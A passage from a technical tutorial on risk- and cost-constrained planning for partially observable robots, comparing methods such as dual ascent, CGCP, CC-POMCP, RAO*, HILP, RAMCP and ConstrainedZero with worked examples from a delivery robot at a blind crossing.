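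To find this price without a diagram, the planner uses the slope of D. If the best policy at the current price costs more than the budget, D falls as λ rises, so the planner should raise the price. If the policy costs less than the budget, the planner should lower it. With a step size α, the rule is:

λ ← max( 0, λ + α [ V_C(π) − ĉ ] )

This procedure is called dual ascent, although here it moves D downwards. The name comes from a convention with the opposite sign.

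### The crossing, round by round

With α = 100,000 and a starting price of 0, the planner goes through these rounds:

| Round | Price | Best plan at that price | Risk | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Drive straight through | 0.005 | +400 |
| 2 | 400 | Drive straight through | 0.005 | +400 |
| 3 | 800 | Drive straight through | 0.005 | +400 |
| 4 | 1,200 | Look first | 0.0005 | −50 |
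| 5 | 1,150 | Look first | 0.0005 | −50 |
| 6 | 1,100 | Drive straight through | 0.005 | +400 |
| 7 to 14 | 1,500 down to 1,150 | Look first | 0.0005 | −50 each |
| 15 | 1,100 | Drive straight through | 0.005 | +400 |

From round 6, the planner repeats a cycle of one direct crossing and eight looks. The price returns to 1,100 at the end of each cycle, so the average risk over the cycle must equal the budget of 0.001. A robot that picks one of the nine plans in a cycle at random follows the best policy.

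If a robot simply uses the latest plan, its risk depends on when planning stops. If it always has time for exactly 96 rounds, it crosses directly every time and takes five times the permitted risk. With 100 rounds, it always looks and uses half the budget. Smaller steps don't solve this. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, for example in proportion to 1/n at round n, the price converges to 1,111, but at that price crossing directly and looking are equally good, and the solver may return either. The planner has to keep both plans and work out how often to use each.

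The early rounds also affect the average. If the price starts at 0 and the rule never has to stop it from going negative, the average excess over the budget in the first K rounds is λ ÷ (αK), where λ is the price after round K. After five rounds this is 0.0022, so a random choice among those five plans has a risk of 0.0032, more than three times the budget. After 95 rounds the average excess falls to 0.00012.

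The price also shows when no policy can meet the budget. If the operator allowed a risk of only 0.0004, even looking first would exceed it by 0.0001, and the price would rise by 10 every round indefinitely. If some policy keeps its cost below the budget by a margin τ, the right price is at most the range of possible total rewards divided by τ. At the crossing, the range is 5 seconds and the margin is 0.0005, so the price never needs to exceed 10,000.

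### Solving for the price in advance

Each new price requires a new plan, and solving a large POMDP hundreds of times is slow. For problems with a visible state, *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) presents CARL, a planner that limits this work by concentrating on what the price change affects. When the state is hidden, there are three main ways to compute a whole policy before the robot sets off.

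The point-based method by Kim and colleagues works backwards over a sample of beliefs, tracking the cost still allowed at each one and solving many small linear programs along the way. A second method, CALP, treats a chosen set of beliefs as if they were visible states and solves one large linear program. Its variables are the expected discounted number of times the robot takes each action at each belief. The budget is a linear constraint on these variables, and λ is the value of relaxing it slightly. At the crossing, the solution is 1/9 for driving on arrival and 8/9 for looking.

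The third method is column generation. *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs* (Walraven and Spaan, 2018) develops it into a solver called CGCP, which keeps a short list of complete policies and alternates between two problems. First, a small linear program finds the best mixture of the listed policies within the budget, and its solution also gives a price on cost. Then a POMDP solver finds the best policy at that price, and CGCP adds it to the list. The algorithm stops when the price no longer changes.

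At the crossing, the list starts with the safest policy, which is to look first. That policy uses only half the budget, so the price is 0, and the POMDP solver adds the policy of driving straight through. The linear program then mixes the two in the ratio 1 to 8 and sets the price at 1,111. No other policy does better at that price. Finding it takes two steps, whereas dual ascent oscillates around the same price indefinitely.

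Walraven and Spaan prove that this procedure ends at an optimal solution if the horizon is finite and the POMDP solver is exact. CGCP uses an approximate solver, because exact ones are too slow for larger problems. CGCP doesn't discount costs, so a designer can use it to limit the probability of failure directly.

Column generation also handles several robots that share a budget, and Walraven and Spaan prove that at most one of them needs to randomise. Suppose 20 robots each make one blind crossing and share a total risk of 0.02. In one optimal solution, two robots always drive straight through, 17 always look, and one drives straight through with probability 2/9. The average risk per robot is 0.001, but a person who meets either of the first two robots faces a much greater risk. An operator who objects to this also needs a risk limit for each robot.

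Ho and colleagues also ran the point-based method in their tests of ARCS. Given the same 300 seconds as CGCP, it earned no reward on the two larger RockSample tasks, where CGCP earned more than 10. In Tunnels, its average cost was 1.62, over the budget of 1.

### CC-POMCP: adjusting the price during the search

CC-POMCP, the planner that Lee and colleagues introduced, adds a price to the tree search POMCP. It needs only a simulator that returns a reward and a cost. It doesn't finish a plan before changing the price, but updates it after every simulated run:

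1. Simulate one run as POMCP does, but at each history h rank the actions by Q_R(h, a) − λQ_C(h, a), plus the usual bonus for actions the search has seldom tried. Here Q_R and Q_C are the average reward and cost so far.
2. Update both averages along the path of the run.
3. Find the best action at the root, without the bonus, and compare its Q_C with the budget. Raise or lower λ accordingly, but keep it between 0 and the upper limit described above.
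4. When time runs out, collect the root actions whose priced values are nearly equal. Choose their probabilities so that the average cost is as close as possible to the budget.

The last step deals with the problem of the latest plan. At the crossing, the search ends with a price near 1,111, and the estimated cost is near 0.005 for driving and 0.0005 for looking. Mixing the two actions gives an average cost of 0.001 only if the planner drives straight through one time in nine.

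After the robot acts, CC-POMCP recalculates the budget to account for the expected cost of the actions it could have drawn instead. If the robot draws "look", the planner subtracts 1/9 × 0.005 for the direct crossing it might have made, then divides the rest by 8/9, the probability of looking. This leaves 0.0005, the expected cost of looking and then driving on. If the robot draws "drive", the same calculation leaves exactly 0 after the crossing, where the recursive rule in the previous section would leave −0.004. The lower expected cost of looking offsets the higher cost of driving directly. Chance events in the world also count at their expected cost. *Threshold UCT* (2024) points out that a 50/50 gamble that costs C if lost adds at least C/2 to a policy's expected cost, whether the agent wins or loses.

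Lee and colleagues first tested CC-POMCP on the small prize problem described earlier, where it converged to the optimal random choice. They then tested it on RockSample with a cost budget of 1. With eight rocks on a 7 by 7 grid, CALP was still over budget after ten minutes of computation, with a cost of 1.20. CC-POMCP had a cost of 0.56 and a higher reward. On the largest version, with about 7.4 million states, CC-POMCP had a cost of 0.69.

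A simpler planner, built for comparison, ignores price and excludes any action whose estimated cost exceeds the budget. On the smallest RockSample task, its cost was 12.74. Early in the search, almost every action appeared to exceed the budget because the simulated runs used poor actions after the first step. The planner then had no actions left to choose from, so it acted at random.

In the video game Pong, where the state is visible, the cost increased with the paddle's distance from the centre of the screen. With a budget of 50, CC-POMCP had a cost of 49.95 and won by an average score of 20.7 to 2.8. With a budget of 30, it had a cost of 30.40 and drew. With a budget of 20, it lost by a wide margin and had a cost of 25.36, more than a quarter over the limit.

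The price can also enforce other kinds of limit. The tail-risk planner by Zhang and colleagues updates its price in the same way but compares the budget with an estimate of CVaR instead of the average cost.

### Continuous sensor readings and positions

POMCP's tree has a separate branch for every observation. If a sensor returns a real number, almost every simulated run produces a new reading, so the search almost never revisits a branch and gathers almost no information about later steps. Jamgochian and colleagues use progressive widening, which adds branches to a node only slowly as its visits increase, so most runs follow an existing branch.

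They apply this to two planners. CPOMCPOW sends one simulated state at a time through the tree, and each node gradually collects states weighted by how well they fit its observation. CPFT-DPW gives each node a full set of particles from the start and updates the whole set at every step of the search. This takes more computation per step but gives each node a better belief. In the LightDark comparison described earlier, CPFT-DPW earned about three times the reward of CPOMCPOW and incurred half the cost.

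These scores are sensitive to settings and chance. In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) also ran CPOMCPOW 100 times on LightDark with a budget of 0.1. Its mean reward was 30.31 (standard error 7.56), compared with 17.1 in the earlier test, at almost the same cost.

Both groups also used a carbon-storage task, in which the planner injects carbon dioxide into an underground rock formation whose shape is only roughly known. A leak counts as a cost, and the budget is zero. In ten runs by Stocco and colleagues, CPOMCPOW had an average cost of only 0.001 but exceeded the budget in eight. A zero budget is awkward for this method because no policy can have a cost below zero, so the price can only rise, and no finite price is sure to be high enough.

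### Exploration can make a safe action look costly

Tree search has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. The cost of those trials goes into the averages further up the tree, even though the robot would never take those actions.

Suppose the robot at the crossing looks and sees a person. Waiting costs nothing, while driving on has an expected cost of 0.5. If the search tries driving in one of every ten simulated runs that reach this point, the average cost there is 0.05. The robot sees a person on 0.9 percent of its looks, so this adds 0.00045 to the estimated cost of looking, raising it from 0.0005 to 0.00095. If the search tries driving more than one time in nine, the estimate exceeds the limit of 0.001, and the price rises even though the real plan is well within the budget.

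Jamgochian and colleagues correct this by having each node send its parent the cost of the lowest-cost action found there so far, instead of the cost that the simulated run incurred. In the example, that action is waiting, so the estimate for looking returns to 0.0005. On LightDark, this correction reduced the estimated cost of a first move of five steps towards the light from 0.32, more than three times the budget, to 0.00.

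The correction can make estimates too low. Suppose a node has ten actions, each with a 1% chance of a cost of 1, and the search has tried each of them 20 times. At least one action has almost certainly shown no cost, so the search backs up 0 from that node when the true minimum is 0.01. The estimate can also be too low because the robot considers reward as well as cost, so it may not take the lowest-cost action later. The estimate is still useful if the robot keeps a running budget, because it then amounts to reserving just enough for the safest way to finish, as the delivery robot did on its route of ten crossings.

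### One price for the whole tree

CC-POMCP and CPOMCPOW set the price according to the cost at the root but apply the same price at every node. Stocco and colleagues argue that this makes the search short-sighted, because the best plan may need a low price at first and a high one later.

Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 1 and can take a detour, with a reward of 1 and no cost, or enter a lane. In the lane it can hurry, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, or go slowly, for a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. If the planner scores each option as its reward minus the price times its cost, hurrying scores highest at any price below 3 and the detour scores highest at any price above 3. Going slowly is the best single route within the budget, but no single price makes the search favour it.

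When the budget limits average cost, a planner in theory loses nothing by missing the plans that no price selects, because some mixture of other plans earns at least as much reward at the same average cost. For example, a robot that hurries one time in three and otherwise takes the detour has an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 4, which is better than going slowly every time. But this mixture has a cost of 3 in a third of its runs, while going slowly never exceeds the budget. The argument for several prices is therefore strongest when the operator cares about individual runs, or when the search is too short to find a good mixture.

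Stocco and colleagues give each history h its own price λ(h), starting from the parent node's price. The planner carries a remaining budget down the tree, using the same rule as Ho and colleagues. After every simulated run, it raises λ(h) if the estimated cost from h onward exceeds the remaining budget there, and lowers it otherwise. In the example, the price inside the lane can rise above 3.5, making it better to go slowly than to hurry, while the price at the entrance stays below 2, so the robot still enters.

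They tested this recursive dual ascent on LightDark, the carbon-storage task and a version of Tiger, in which an agent listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors. Each planner ran 100 times on each task, except carbon storage, where it ran ten times.

| Task | Budget | One price: reward | One price: cost | One price: runs over budget | Local prices: reward | Local prices: cost | Local prices: runs over budget |
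|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.9 | −4.83 | 0.66 | 59% | −16.17 | 0.30 | 27% |
| LightDark | 0.1 | 30.31 | 0.092 | 10% | 28.00 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Carbon storage | 0 | 3.90 | 0.001 | 80% | 3.93 | 0.001 | 90% |

LightDark is the clearest success. The planner with local prices spent 63 percent of its search on a five-step first move, the largest safe one, compared with 49 percent for the original planner. It chose that move in 82 percent of runs, compared with 65 percent for the original. Average cost fell by more than four fifths, while reward fell by an amount well within the sampling error.

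On Tiger, the better choice depends on whether the operator wants to limit average cost or the share of runs over budget. With a single price, the agent met the budget on average but often opened a door immediately. Local prices made it listen first, which more than halved the share of runs over budget but considerably lowered the reward. On carbon storage, the two planners performed about equally. Stocco and colleagues suggest that one high price is enough when the budget is zero, although both planners exceeded that budget in most runs.

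Local prices also take longer to settle, since each must converge separately. *Threshold UCT* uses Pareto curves instead of prices, which record the best reward available at each level of cost. A curve for the lane would include both hurrying and going slowly, so the planner could still choose either.

### What the guarantees cover

Lee and colleagues prove that, as the number of simulated runs grows without limit, CC-POMCP either moves the price in the right direction or already has a cost very close to the budget. The proof assumes that the planner discards its search tree after each price change, which the published algorithm does not do. The result also does not bound the cost after one second of search, or any other fixed time. If a short search samples no collisions, the planner lowers the price and estimates that driving straight through has zero cost.

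Zaccaria and colleagues proved a result for a finite number of rounds, in the harder case where the agent doesn't know the probabilities and has to learn by acting. Their algorithm treats the last l actions and l + 1 observations as if they were the state. Each round, it estimates the value of every action at the current price, shifts probability towards the better actions, and then adjusts the price by the dual ascent rule.

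The theorem relies on three assumptions. Some policy must have a cost below the budget by a positive margin ξ. The value estimates must have a limited average error. Old information must also fade, meaning that if two agents with different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by at least a fixed factor, 1 − κ.

The last assumption fails at the blind crossing if the person stands still. Suppose one robot has seen a person and is certain someone is there, while another has looked and seen nobody. Both look again and see nobody. The first robot stays certain, because the sensor misses one person in ten, but the second lowers its probability from 0.00101 to 0.0001, so their beliefs move further apart. The same happens with any hidden hazard that stays put, such as rocks in a tunnel. The assumption suits worlds that change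 quickly compared with how much each observation reveals.

Under these assumptions, the average loss of reward and the average excess over the budget are both bounded by the sum of three errors. One comes from the limited window, one from the value estimates, and one, proportional to 1/√K, from stopping after K rounds. The window changes any policy's expected cost by at most:

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ ÷ (1 − γ)²

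δ(l) shrinks by a constant factor with each extra step in the window, but it starts out large. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, a window of four steps gives 12.5, which is more than the largest possible total cost of 10. Eleven steps would reduce it to about 0.1, but the four actions and five labels of the paper's grid would then produce about 10¹⁵ possible windows. If κ is known, the designer can tighten the budget by δ(l). Any policy that meets the tighter budget in the window model then also meets the true budget. Tightening the budget this way requires ξ to be more than twice δ(l).

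The third error is also large in practice. With the grid's discount factor, four actions and a budget of 0.692, the full bound permits an excess of about 3.6 after 10,000 rounds, even with a perfect window and perfect estimates. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 13 million rounds. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how errors shrink than for certifying a particular robot. In the experiments, the average excess moved towards zero as the number of rounds grew, and longer windows brought it closer.

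The guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, not any single round or the final policy. A robot can achieve that average by drawing one of the K policies at random before each run, as with the nine plans at the crossing. But a learning robot has to act while it learns, and the first three plans at the crossing drive straight through at five times the permitted risk. Zaccaria and colleagues leave safe exploration and guarantees for the final policy to future work.

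## Planners that exclude actions with too high a failure probability

Some planners estimate the probability that each action will lead to a failure and discard the actions for which it is too high. A penalty for failure, by contrast, makes a dangerous action less attractive but never rules it out. To estimate these probabilities, a planner must combine the risks of successive steps correctly and make assumptions about parts of the tree it has not yet searched.

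### Combining the risk of several steps

Let r(b) be the probability that the present state is already a failure. The execution risk at b, or the probability of failure from that belief onward, is then:

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σₒ Pr(o) × er(bₒ)

This is the risk now, plus the chance of surviving now times the average later risk. The probability of each observation, Pr(o), and the belief that follows it, bₒ, are both conditional on the robot having survived. *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions* (Khonji and Khalifa, 2023) calculates this "safe belief" by removing the failure states, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then applying the usual update for the next action and observation.

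The assumption of survival matters when one hidden fact affects several steps. Suppose the delivery robot drives through the blind crossing and straight back without looking, and anyone behind the wall stays there. A person is there with probability 0.01, and each pass then has a 0.5 probability of hitting them, so the risk of the first pass is 0.005. A safe first pass lowers the probability that a person is there to 0.005 ÷ 0.995, or 0.00503, and the risk of the second pass to 0.00251. The total risk is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00251 = 0.0075. A direct calculation gives the same total, because a person is there with probability 0.01 and the robot would hit them on one of the two passes with probability 0.75.

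A planner that kept the original belief for the second pass would calculate a risk of 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005, or almost 0.01, which is a third too high. Over 100 passes it would calculate 39 percent, although the true risk can never exceed 1 percent, the probability that anyone is there.

Ignoring survival can also make the estimate too low. Suppose an unseen obstacle is equally likely to be in either of two lanes, and a robot must drive through both. The robot is certain to hit it, but a planner that used a risk of 0.5 for each lane would estimate 0.75. This error is small when failures are rare. For two steps with overall failure probabilities p and p′, the formula p + (1 − p)p′ underestimates the true risk by at most p × p′, which is 0.000025 if both are 0.005. When the limit on failure probability is low, a planner that ignores survival is therefore more likely to be too cautious than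 not cautious enough.

### RAO*: searching forward with optimistic estimates

RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) derived execution risk systematically for POMDPs and built a planner of the same name around it. The planner grows a tree of beliefs from the starting belief and keeps extending the plan that currently looks best. At the edge of the tree, it uses two heuristics to quickly estimate the reward and risk beyond, which must never underestimate the reward or overestimate the risk.

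MIT News' *Automatic contingency planning* illustrates such an estimate with a car journey. If driving in a straight line at the maximum permitted speed would take too long, so would every real route, and the planner can discard them all without examining any. Similarly, if a risk estimate that is never too high exceeds the limit, the true risk does too, so the planner can cut off that branch without losing any plan that meets the limit.

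The limit applies to the whole plan, so the planner has to work out how much risk each branch may take. Rearranging the recursion gives the most that is possible after observation o, if the whole plan from b has a limit of Δ:

Δₒ = [ (Δ − r(b)) ÷ (1 − r(b)) − estimated risk of the other branches ] ÷ Pr(o)

The estimated risk of each of the other branches is weighted by the probability of its observation. At the crossing, Δ is 0.001, and a robot that looks sees a person with probability 0.009. If the planner has not searched the other branch and assumes it has no risk, it can allow a risk of at most 0.001 ÷ 0.009, or 0.111, after seeing a person. Driving at a visible person has a risk of 0.5, so the planner removes that action immediately. Once it finds that seeing nobody and driving on contributes 0.0005, the allowance falls to 0.056. This is still far above 0.001 because a chance constraint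 averages over observations.

Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on restoring a power supply and on planning for autonomous science agents. The method also suits missions with different limits for different failures. MIT News gives the example of an underwater robot that should have a 90 percent chance of taking all its readings and a 99.9 percent chance of not hitting a rock face at high speed. In *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang, Jasour and colleagues describe a later version that plans for a vehicle among others that choose their own manoeuvres.

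### Is the resulting plan optimal?

Santana and colleagues describe the policies as optimal among deterministic ones over a finite horizon, but Khonji and Khalifa state that these policies may fall arbitrarily far short of the optimum.

All branches of a policy share one limit on failure probability, so the best action in one state depends on how much risk the rest of the policy takes, as Ayton and Williams (2018) point out in *Vulcan*. Suppose two observations are equally likely and a risky shortcut is available after each, but the limit allows only one. The first shortcut saves one second and the second saves ten. A planner that chooses an action for the first branch without considering the second may take the first shortcut, which rules out the better one.

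Khonji and Khalifa avoid this by choosing the actions in all branches together. Unrolling the recursion turns the total risk into a sum, where each term is the probability of reaching a belief safely times the risk there. They give every action at every point in the tree a variable that is 1 if the plan includes it and 0 otherwise. Reward and risk are both linear in these variables, so a standard integer programming solver can find the best plan. Their planner, HILP, solves a series of these integer programs on a growing part of the tree, using the same kind of optimistic estimates at the edge of that part.

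On grids where a robot senses only how many walls are next to it and has to avoid risky cells, HILP found a better plan than RAO* in less time in all 24 settings. On a 5 by 5 grid with a horizon of six steps and a risk limit of 0.1, HILP scored 10.86 in 10.6 seconds and RAO* scored 11.66 in 48.6 seconds, where lower scores are better. Two optimal planners would have scored the same, so this version of RAO* was not always optimal. It is unclear from the comparison alone whether the cause is the algorithm or its implementation.

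The number of states made little difference to planning time. With 10,000 cells instead of 25, HILP took 7.1 seconds for the same horizon and limit. The horizon mattered much more, because the full tree grows 12-fold with each step, from 785 nodes at three steps to 1.36 million at six. HILP examined 1 to 3 percent of the six-step tree on the small grid, but a horizon of eight steps still took more than 100 seconds. For a robot that decides ten times a second, six steps cover 0.6 seconds. These planners are therefore better suited to large steps, such as choosing the next street, than to steering.

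### What happens if the search stops early

A risk estimate that is never too high can safely be used to discard plans, but not to approve them. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with a small problem that has a risk limit of 2/3. RAO* has found a plan whose explored part carries a 1/4 chance of reaching a bad state, and another part is still unexplored. The simplest heuristic assigns the unexplored part no risk, so the plan appears to have a risk of 1/4. If the search stops there, the robot will follow this plan. But every deterministic plan that makes the same choice has a true risk of 3/4, because the unexplored part adds another 1/2.

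Completing the search would have revealed the error. But a robot that must act within a second may have to stop searching before then, and nothing in the estimate shows that it is too low.

Chatterjee and colleagues fix this in RAMCP, a risk-aware version of the tree search POMCP, by making the opposite assumption, that everything the search has not yet explored is a failure. The upper bound on the lowest achievable risk therefore starts at 1. The planner simulates many runs and stores the acceptable histories in a separate tree. As these histories account for more of the total probability, the bound falls. When time runs out, the planner solves a linear program over this tree to choose the probability of each action, then plans again after the next observation.

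Suppose the search has found only the history in which the robot at the crossing looks, sees nobody and crosses safely. This history has a probability of 0.9905, so the upper bound on risk is 0.0095, nearly ten times the limit. When the search also finds that the robot can wait after seeing a person, it adds 0.009 to the total probability of safe histories, and the bound falls to 0.0005. If RAO* stopped before exploring that second branch, it would count the branch as safe without having found a safe action there.

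Under RAMCP's assumption, a low limit requires a nearly complete search. A ten-step route with five equally likely observations at each step has about 9.8 million possible observation sequences. To bring the bound down to 0.1 percent, the planner would have to find acceptable histories covering 99.9 percent of the total probability. The approach is much easier to use with a limit of 10 percent than with one of 0.1 percent.

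### Testing one history at a time

Another way to avoid the shared limit is to replace it with a stricter test that each branch can pass or fail on its own. Ayton and Williams do this in Vulcan, a Monte Carlo tree search for problems with visible states. Their test applies to a single history, and they prove that a policy stays within the limit if every safe history it can produce passes. When a history fails the test, the search deletes the last action in that history and continues as if it had never existed. If no actions remain at a state, the search deletes the action that led there.

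The test is sufficient but not necessary, so Vulcan also rejects some policies that would have met the limit. On problems small enough to solve exactly, the average loss was a few percent. In return, Vulcan was 50 to 600 times as fast as methods that explore every state, and more than ten times as fast as heuristic forward search on large problems. It found a policy for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes.

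Vulcan's limit can also depend on the expected reward. Ayton and Williams use the example of an underwater vehicle taking samples in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. With a fixed limit, the vehicle might approach dangerous rocks for a slightly better sample, or avoid them even when the sample is exceptional. Vulcan therefore lets the permitted risk rise with expected reward, as long as each further unit of reward adds no more risk than the one before. This suits an exploration vehicle better than a delivery robot among pedestrians, because a more valuable parcel does not justify putting people at greater risk.

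A short search can leave some outcomes unexamined. Ayton and Williams expect the returned policy to meet the limit for high-probability outcomes, because the search visits those most often. But when failures are rare, most of the risk may come from outcomes the search didn't examine.

### Deleting actions that lead to an unsafe belief

When the state is hidden, a planner can apply a similar test to beliefs. Zhitnikov and Indelman require the probability of being safe to stay above a threshold, such as 0.999, at every belief in the tree. Their search goes through these steps:

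1. Move down the tree and choose an action as ordinary tree search does.
2. Update the belief for the action alone, and check it against the threshold.
3. Sample an observation, update the belief again, and repeat the check.
4. If either belief fails, delete the action and remove its contribution from the averages and visit counts higher up.
5. If both pass, discard the particles in which the robot has already failed, resample the rest to the original number, and continue.

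The fourth step prevents trials of bad actions from distorting the estimates for good ones, which can happen in planners that penalize failure. The fifth step conditions on survival, as the execution-risk recursion does, but uses particles instead of exact probabilities.

The check before the observation covers observations that the search hasn't sampled, because it uses the average risk over all possible observations. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe belief with probability 0.02 and a risk of 0.06, and otherwise to a belief with a risk of 0.0002. The average is 0.0014, so a limit of 0.001 excludes the action before the search samples any observations. If the risk at the unsafe belief is 0.04 instead, the average is just under 0.001 and the action passes this check. The search then deletes the action only if it samples the observation that leads to the unsafe belief, and there is an 82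 percent chance that ten samples will all miss it.

Zhitnikov and Indelman guarantee that whenever the search stops, every belief in the tree meets the threshold. Penalty-based planners offer a weaker guarantee, because they meet their constraint only as the search continues indefinitely. But Zhitnikov and Indelman's guarantee doesn't cover observations that the search never sampled, and it assumes the particles represent the belief exactly. It also limits the risk at each belief separately, so the total risk can still grow with the number of steps.

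Searching longer can make the planner stricter. Every sampled belief must meet the safety requirement, so one very unlikely bad observation is enough to exclude an action, and a longer search is more likely to find one. If sensor or motion errors have no upper limit, the planner may eventually exclude every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore assume that the starting belief and the robot's movements are bounded. The earlier *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2022) includes a confidence parameter that lets the designer relax the requirement.

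In tests on several simulated problems with continuous states and observations, the 2024 planner chose much safer actions than the baseline planner, even after very few simulated runs. It also did consistently better on the objective, which the paper attributes to removing the deleted actions from the averages. The paper also proves that a version of the algorithm converges at an exponential rate.

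### ConstrainedZero: predicting failure with a neural network

Searching every branch to its end is too slow for long missions. ConstrainedZero, by Moss and colleagues, searches only part of the way ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the rest. The network takes a summary of the belief and outputs a preference among actions, the expected return, and the probability of failure from that belief onward.

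Training alternates between planning and learning. The planner runs many simulations and records the belief at each step, the actions the search favoured, the return that followed, and whether a failure occurred at that step or later. The network learns to predict these results, and the planner uses the improved network in the next round.

During the search, the planner calculates the probability p of an immediate failure from the belief. The network, or the search further down the tree, supplies the later failure probability p′. The planner combines them as:

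p + δ(1 − p)p′

Here δ is a discount on later failures. The average of this quantity over all visits to action a at belief b is F(b, a), the estimated risk of taking that action. The search chooses the action with the highest value of

Q̄(b, a) + c P(b, a) √N(b) ÷ (1 + N(b, a))

among those for which F(b, a) ≤ Δ′(b). Q̄ is the average return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the network's preference for the action, N counts visits, and c sets the strength of exploration. The same limit applies when the planner finally chooses an action for the robot.

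The threshold Δ′(b) is not fixed. Each belief has its own working threshold Δ(b), which starts at the designer's target Δ₀ and changes after every update of F:

- If F(b, a) is above Δ(b), add η(1 − Δ₀).
- Otherwise, subtract ηΔ₀.

The step size η is a positive number. The planner then keeps Δ(b) between the lowest and highest estimated risks among the actions it has tried, so at least one of those actions is always admissible. It sets Δ′(b) to the larger of Δ₀ and Δ(b). The method comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical technique for keeping prediction errors at a chosen rate over time.

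### What the experiments found

Moss and colleagues tested ConstrainedZero on LightDark, aircraft collision avoidance and carbon storage. They also removed parts of it to see which ones mattered. The table gives the share of runs that failed and the average return across 100 random seeds.

| Version | LightDark (limit 0.01): failures | Return | Aircraft (limit 0.01): failures | Return | Carbon storage (limit 0.05): failures | Return |
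|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 0.01 | 13.07 | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.05 | 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.66 | 27.47 | 0.03 | −1.00 | 0.69 | 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 0.01 | 1.86 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 6.87 |
| Network's action preference only | 0.01 | 12.88 | 0.00 | −0.86 | 0.06 | 2.45 |
| Network's expected return only | 0.72 | 28.00 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.38 | 4.27 |
| Network's failure probability only | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −1.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

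The full planner stayed within all three limits in these runs, although 100 runs are too few to confirm a limit of 0.01. The unsafe versions earn high returns partly because failures carry no penalty here. On LightDark, an agent that stops early without knowing its position often fails, but it collects a larger discounted reward when it happens to be in the right place.

A fixed threshold led to failure in two thirds of runs on LightDark and carbon storage. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold does not respond to the outcomes of the planner's actions. The way the planner applies the threshold probably contributes too. It multiplies each action's score by 1 if the action is admissible and by 0 if it isn't, so when every action is over the threshold, all the scores are 0 and the choice no longer depends on risk. A planner could avoid this by taking the action with the lowest estimated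 risk whenever none is admissible, but the experiment did not test this. The results therefore show that a fixed threshold needs some rule for this case, but not that raising the threshold is the best rule.

Most of the planner's performance comes from training. The network's action preference alone did almost as well as the full planner, with only slightly lower returns and one extra failure per 100 runs on carbon storage. Without the network, the search failed in about a third of aircraft encounters and in every carbon-storage run. An agent that looked one step ahead and only minimised the failure probability also did poorly, failing in 80 percent of LightDark runs and earning no return on carbon storage.

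### Treating failures at different steps as independent

Moss and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent. With δ = 1, the formula is exactly the execution-risk recursion if p′ is the later risk given survival. But ConstrainedZero calculates the next belief without conditioning on survival. On the trip through the crossing and back, exact unconditioned beliefs would give a risk of almost 0.01 instead of 0.0075. Training may correct some of this error if simulated runs end at the first failure, because the network then gets later beliefs only from runs that survived.

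Two of the three tasks barely test the assumption. In LightDark, the only failure is stopping in the wrong place, which ends the run. In the aircraft task, a failure can happen only when the time to collision reaches zero. The planner therefore never has to combine an immediate risk with a later one in either task. Carbon storage is a better test because a leak could occur at several stages of injection, and the same hidden rock formation affects all of them.

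The discount can cause an error in the more dangerous direction, because any δ below 1 makes F understate later failures, just as discounting makes expected cost understate them.

The network's input can also cause errors, because Moss and colleagues summarise each belief by its mean and standard deviation, which can hide a small chance of being in a dangerous place. Suppose a vehicle's position error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre, with a drop 5 metres to one side. If the error follows a normal distribution, the probability of being at or over the edge is about 0.0000003. If the error is instead 0 with probability 0.96 and 5 metres to each side with probability 0.02, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but the probability of being at the edge is 0.02. The network would predict the same later risk for both. The immediate risk p does not have this problem, because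 the planner calculates it from the belief itself.

Zhitnikov and Indelman also object that the network learns from simulated runs, so its error under real conditions is unknown, and that nobody can say in advance how large the network must be to predict failure accurately.

### A threshold that can rise above the target

Because the planner uses the larger of Δ₀ and Δ(b), adaptation can only loosen the designer's limit. With a target of 0.01, one estimate above the threshold raises Δ(b) 99 times as much as one estimate below the threshold lowers it.

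Suppose the robot at the crossing has a third option, slowing down without stopping, with a risk of 0.003. The target is 0.001 and η is 0.01. After the search tries driving straight through, the threshold may rise to 0.005, the highest risk among the actions. Each later update with an admissible action lowers it by only 0.00001. Slowing down therefore stays admissible for about 200 updates, and the threshold takes 400 to return to the target. If the search stops after 100 of these updates, the robot may slow down instead of looking, at three times the target risk.

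Moss and colleagues cite a proof that the adaptive threshold converges to the target over time. But the update rule directly controls how often estimates exceed the threshold. On average, the threshold stays steady when estimates exceed it in a fraction Δ₀ of updates. With Δ₀ = 0.01, this happens in one update in 100, which is different from a failure probability of 0.01. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may deviate from the target when the planner relies on approximations, and add that a fixed threshold would not guarantee the desired safety either.

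The rule also hides the case in which no action meets the target, because the planner raises the threshold until an action is admissible. A designer who uses this method should record every decision for which F(b, a) exceeds Δ₀, so that the operator can see how often this happens and by how much.

### Choosing between these planners

The planners that handle the largest problems under partial observability offer the weakest guarantees about total risk. A delivery robot choosing among a few streets and crossings can run a complete search with HILP, which keeps the calculated risk of the whole plan within the limit. For a long mission with continuous sensor readings, the realistic choices are Zhitnikov and Indelman's search, which checks the risk at each belief but not over the whole plan, and ConstrainedZero, which estimates total risk but cannot guarantee that it stays within the limit.

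| Planner | Problems it handles | Guarantee about risk | Main demand on computation |
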